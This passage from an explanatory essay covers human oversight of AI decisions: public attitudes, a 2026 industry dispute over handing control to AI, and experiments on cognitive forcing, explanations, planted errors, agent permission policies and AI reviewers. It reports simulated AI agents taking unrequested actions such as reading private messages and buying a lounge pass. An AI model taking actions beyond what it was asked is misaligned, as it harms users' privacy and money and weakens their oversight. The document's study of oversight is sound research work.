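Public opinion also has limited influence here. Ontario's government had already permitted the tests, and Waymo plans to carry passengers in Toronto in 2028. Only 11 per cent of respondents wanted an ongoing paid service as the next step, while 35 per cent wanted more testing with a driver and no public driverless rides. Support for allowing paid driverless rides was 47 per cent among people aged 18 to 34 and 22 per cent among those aged 65 and over. Opposition may therefore fade as younger people replace older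 ones, unless people become more cautious as they age.

The answer depends on which human the AI would replace. In a 2021 poll by IE University in Madrid, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm, though 69 per cent of British respondents were against it. Some of those in favour were probably judging their politicians more than the algorithm. Someone who would replace a member of parliament may still want a doctor to read her scan, so distrust of officials is poor evidence that the public would give up human checks in general.

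Ji's paper, a philosophical argument with no survey data, raises a deeper doubt about what people's choices show. It concerns life-shaping decisions, such as which career to pursue. Ji borrows the term "opting" for facing such a decision as one's own, as opposed to drifting into a future through inertia or procedure. An AI that ranks the available paths can leave people with the appearance of opting while it shapes which futures seem realistic. The idea may extend to human checks, which a society could lose by drifting. Patients might accept a quicker renewal and passengers a cheaper ride without anyone asking whether they wanted a world with no doctor or driver available.

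### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should deliberately hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning, like the case for robotaxis, is that once an AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do, keeping a human in charge leads to more deaths.

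Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible".

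The same day, Amodei rejected the view ascribed to him. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to govern themselves. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject, although he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight.

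Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) gives his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's. Such a belief can help make that outcome happen, because officials have little reason to defend a human check they expect to lose anyway.

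Amodei mainly argued that his critics had confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He added that some automation may need to slow down or stop, particularly if AI develops its own successors without adequate human supervision. His distinction is clear for a car but less so for a benefits office, where deciding a claim is both a task and an exercise of state power over a citizen. An executive could sincerely support democratic control and still sell that office an AI that decides every claim alone.

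## What keeps a human check worth having?

A human check is worth having if the reviewer stops enough of the AI's errors to make up for her time and the correct decisions she overturns. Researchers have tested several ways to improve that balance. Most help her to look at the case or recognise an error, and some make her more willing to overrule the AI, but none restores her power to overrule it if her manager has taken that power away.

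| Remedy | What it mainly helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Looking, willingness | The reviewer does the whole task herself |
| Explanations that are quick to check | Recognising errors | A bad explanation can persuade |
| Planted errors | Looking | Extra cases and some false alarms |
| Fewer and clearer approval requests | Looking, recognising errors | Some actions go ahead unseen |
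| Audits of samples and outcomes | Recognising patterns of error | Most single errors get through |
| AI reviewers | Looking at every case | They may miss what the first AI missed |

### Deciding first

A reviewer who forms her own view before seeing the AI's answer can't anchor on that answer while doing so. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two similar ones with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The researchers call the last three designs "cognitive forcing" because they push people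 to think before they accept an answer.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and 48 per cent of the time under the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the result isn't evidence that deciding first works better than the other two.

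People who liked and trusted their design more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that keeps whichever interface its users rate highest may therefore discard the one that helps them catch more errors. The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, though. Average liking was 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance, and people who distrust an AI may both rate it badly and reject its mistakes. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a view that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, while professionals in high-stakes work may put up with them. A benefits office can also require its clerks to decide first.

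Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work more mentally demanding. But users found questions about what would happen if a step changed more helpful, so user ratings would again have led a company to the less effective design. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions other work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

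Doctors scored about the same whether they saw an AI's opinion before or after making their own decision. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who decided first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. The AI by itself scored at least as well as either group that used it, so doctors could do well mostly by accepting good advice, and the trial provides little evidence of whether they would catch bad advice. Doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the AI, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced its analysis despite an instruction to analyse the case independently.

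In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI each decide a case alone, and that a second person decides if the two disagree. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 existing human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who took the AI's advice.

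All of that gain came from cases where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than people with advice. People who had correctly disagreed with the AI kept their answer 80 per cent of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time, because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases. So the procedure suits an office that wants fewer errors overall, but not one that employs clerks to stop the AI's errors. It also takes more work, because the second person had to step in on 22 to 49 per cent of cases. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take 1,220 to 1,490 human decisions.

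### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations meant to help a reviewer recognise an AI's errors often just make the AI more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had 1,626 people judge reviews of beer and books or answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong, and people were no more accurate than when they saw only how confident the AI was.

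Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations fail to reduce overreliance when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes. They reduced it on harder mazes, because checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were simpler and when correct answers paid more.

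This fits the model of the clerk, for whom a $2 check was worthwhile only if the AI got more than 0.5 per cent of decisions wrong. If each fact in a draft linked to its source page in the claimant's file, and this cut the cost of a check to 50 cents, checking would be worthwhile above an error rate of 0.125 per cent. The clerk, who had stopped checking when the rate fell to 0.4 per cent, would start again, and the errors that get through would fall from 40 to 8 in 10,000 decisions.

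Research on language models supports giving people something they can check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an earlier study in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. That study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found that sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased it on correct ones. People also took inconsistencies in an explanation as a sign that something was wrong. Sources presumably help only if they are relevant and the links work.

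The format of the AI's answer matters too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. Lists of possible diagnoses, a format doctors are used to, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* combined explanations with forcing by leaving out part of the explanation, so that people had to work out the rest. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. At least on tasks where anyone can verify the answer, it seems better to make checking easy than to make people work out part of the explanation themselves.

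### Planting errors to see who catches them

To deal with the problem of rare targets, airport security services use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and afterwards shows screeners whether they spotted them. This gives screeners more to find and lets their managers measure how many they miss.

A benefits office could do the same. Suppose the AI drafts 10,000 decisions, and the office adds 100 drafts it knows are wrong. The clerk catches 60 of those and 24 of the AI's own errors. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, she catches about 60 per cent of errors, so the AI probably made about 40 (24 divided by 0.6) and about 16 got through. Without the planted errors, the manager would know only that she had correctly rejected 24 drafts. He couldn't tell whether the AI had made few errors and she had caught most of them, or it had made many and she had missed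 most.

The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures were much better at catching wrong digits than figures that broke a rule about what to count, so an office that planted only wrong digits would badly overestimate how well its staff catch errors. Offices should plant errors like those that have led to successful appeals.

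Researchers have mostly used planted errors to measure vigilance, not to sustain it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists this way. The supposed AI was right on the first ten mammograms, to establish its credibility, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40, a far higher error rate than most reviewers would face.

Planting errors regularly would probably keep clerks more alert, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But in the experiment with programmers, a single success seemed to undo the vigilance that followed a failure, so an office would have to keep planting errors and promptly tell clerks what they had missed. It would also need a reliable way to withdraw the false drafts before they affected anyone. Clerks who expect planted errors may reject more correct drafts, so the office should score those mistakes too.

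### Asking about fewer things

People who supervise AI agents get tired of approving harmless actions, and one remedy is to let them decide routine cases in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

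One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewed each action and passed doubtful ones to the user. The third group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 60% |
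| An AI first, then the user | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The rules protected people least because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. No task in the simulation required private data, so "never" would have blocked every intrusion without interfering with any task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People felt about equally in control in all three groups.

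Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Participants couldn't know what their rules would cover, and no real money or messages were at stake. The difference between the rules and approving every action is statistically reliable, but the difference from the AI's review is not after a correction for multiple comparisons.

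Yan's results also cast doubt on the idea that people read more carefully when they have less to read. The AI's review cut the requests from 18 to 10, yet people approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw all 18. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, since Anthropic's testers became much less careful only over a longer session.

A better reason to ask less often is that most actions aren't worth a person's time. Suppose 0.4 per cent of an agent's actions are mistakes, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the ones she reviews. If a mistake costs $5 to undo, a check saves less than two cents on average. If it can't be undone and costs $5,000, a check saves $16. An organisation should therefore send a person the irreversible and expensive actions, let the agent do the rest without asking, and keep a record of those so that somebody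 can reverse them.

The requests that remain need to be clear. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be reversed, and letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. These measures depend on sorting actions correctly, which can go wrong. When Yan had an AI classify tools by what they could do, a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it was supposed to cover.

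### Samples, outcomes and AI reviewers

An office that can't justify checking every decision can check a random sample. If a clerk examines 500 of 10,000 decisions, the checks cost $1,000 instead of $20,000. At an error rate of 0.4 per cent, the sample contains about two errors. If an update raises the rate to 2 per cent, the sample contains about ten, and a clerk who catches 80 per cent of them will find about eight. The office would then notice that the system had become worse, which it couldn't do if the clerk had stopped checking. But 95 per cent of the errors fall outside the sample and still reach claimants, so sampling suits decisions that the office can reverse.

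Outcomes across many cases can reveal errors that nobody could see in a single file. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score but could depart from it. They used that discretion differently for defendants of different races who had the same score, which became visible only when researchers analysed the combined data. An office should therefore audit its reviewers' overrides as well as the AI's decisions.

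Outcome data are also incomplete. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit may never appeal. Lumbroso argues that whoever makes an important decision should record what would have changed it, so that someone else can test the reasoning. A clerk might write that she refused a claim because the applicant's savings exceeded the limit, and an auditor could then check the bank statement. Lumbroso's examples come mostly from one person's projects, so the proposal still needs a proper test.

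AI reviewers can examine every case without getting bored. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model flagged all seven unrequested actions for the user to decide on, along with three of the 11 actions that the tasks required. People still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. Letting the AI block every action it flagged would have protected users better in this simulation, but it would also have stopped the three legitimate actions and any unrequested ones that users were glad of.

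An AI reviewer may have its own bias for or against other AIs. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested eight language models in 2024. The models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms. The researchers then showed them ten predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm, and asked which to bet on. One predictor was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Most models favoured the algorithm, often even when the human was more accurate.

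When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5, the models were much better at choosing the stronger predictor. The inconsistency between their ratings and bets was smaller and slightly reversed, with the ratings favouring algorithms more than the bets did. Since the bias changed direction within two years, an organisation would have to test each new reviewing model, for example by giving it the same work labelled once as human and once as AI. *Human aversion?* (2025) also found that language models' judgements of human advisers depended on whether the researchers disclosed who was human and on the order of the advice. Hiding the source of the work from the reviewing model is an easy precaution.

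Shared blind spots are harder to remove. If a clerk and an AI reviewer each miss 20 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4 per cent. If the AI reviewer misses everything the clerk misses, adding it catches no more errors. The same problem applies to two AIs trained on similar data. An office should therefore plant errors and measure how many the whole system catches, not just how many each part catches.

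### When the reviewer should step back

Much research on how people use AI has aimed to make them rely on it more. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The interventions worked on average, with an effect of 0.23, and changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best (*g* = 0.55). The researchers suggest that future studies test the most promising approaches, such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful or describing the task in more objective terms.

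Neither kind of message shows a clerk whether the draft in front of her is right. Either kind can still improve her results if the AI is usually better than she is. But if she goes from ignoring the AI to always following it, she no longer stops any of its errors. A meta-analysis that counts less aversion as success would record this as an improvement. The same change might be an improvement for a customer, but it ends a reviewer's check on the AI.

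There is a serious case for ending some human checks. In every earlier experiment that Bansal and colleagues list, the AI was clearly better than the people working with it and would have done better alone. In one, people alone could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis supports the same conclusion. But when Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants, the two together did better than either alone. A person's veto is therefore most useful where she is roughly as good as the AI or has information the AI lacks.

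An office can test whether a veto helps by having someone else decide the overruled cases again without seeing either earlier answer. On yes-or-no decisions, overruling the AI raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Overrides can do more good than harm below that threshold if the errors they prevent are worse than the ones they cause. Suppose wrongly stopping a benefit does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying one. A clerk who reverses ten of the AI's decisions to stop a benefit then does more good than harm even if only one of the ten claimants was entitled to the money, because the nine wrong payments together do nine-tenths as much harm as wrongly stopping that one benefit.

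Where the veto fails this test, the office can move its clerks to work that suits them better, such as deciding complicated claims themselves, hearing appeals from people who can explain what the AI got wrong, and auditing samples of the rest. This answers part of Green's objection that a human signature can legitimise a bad system, because the office would no longer present an ineffective signature as a safeguard. But the auditor needs the same four things as the clerk who used to sign the drafts. If she finds that the AI is wrongly refusing disabled claimants but has no authority to suspend it, her audit will protect them no better than the signature did.
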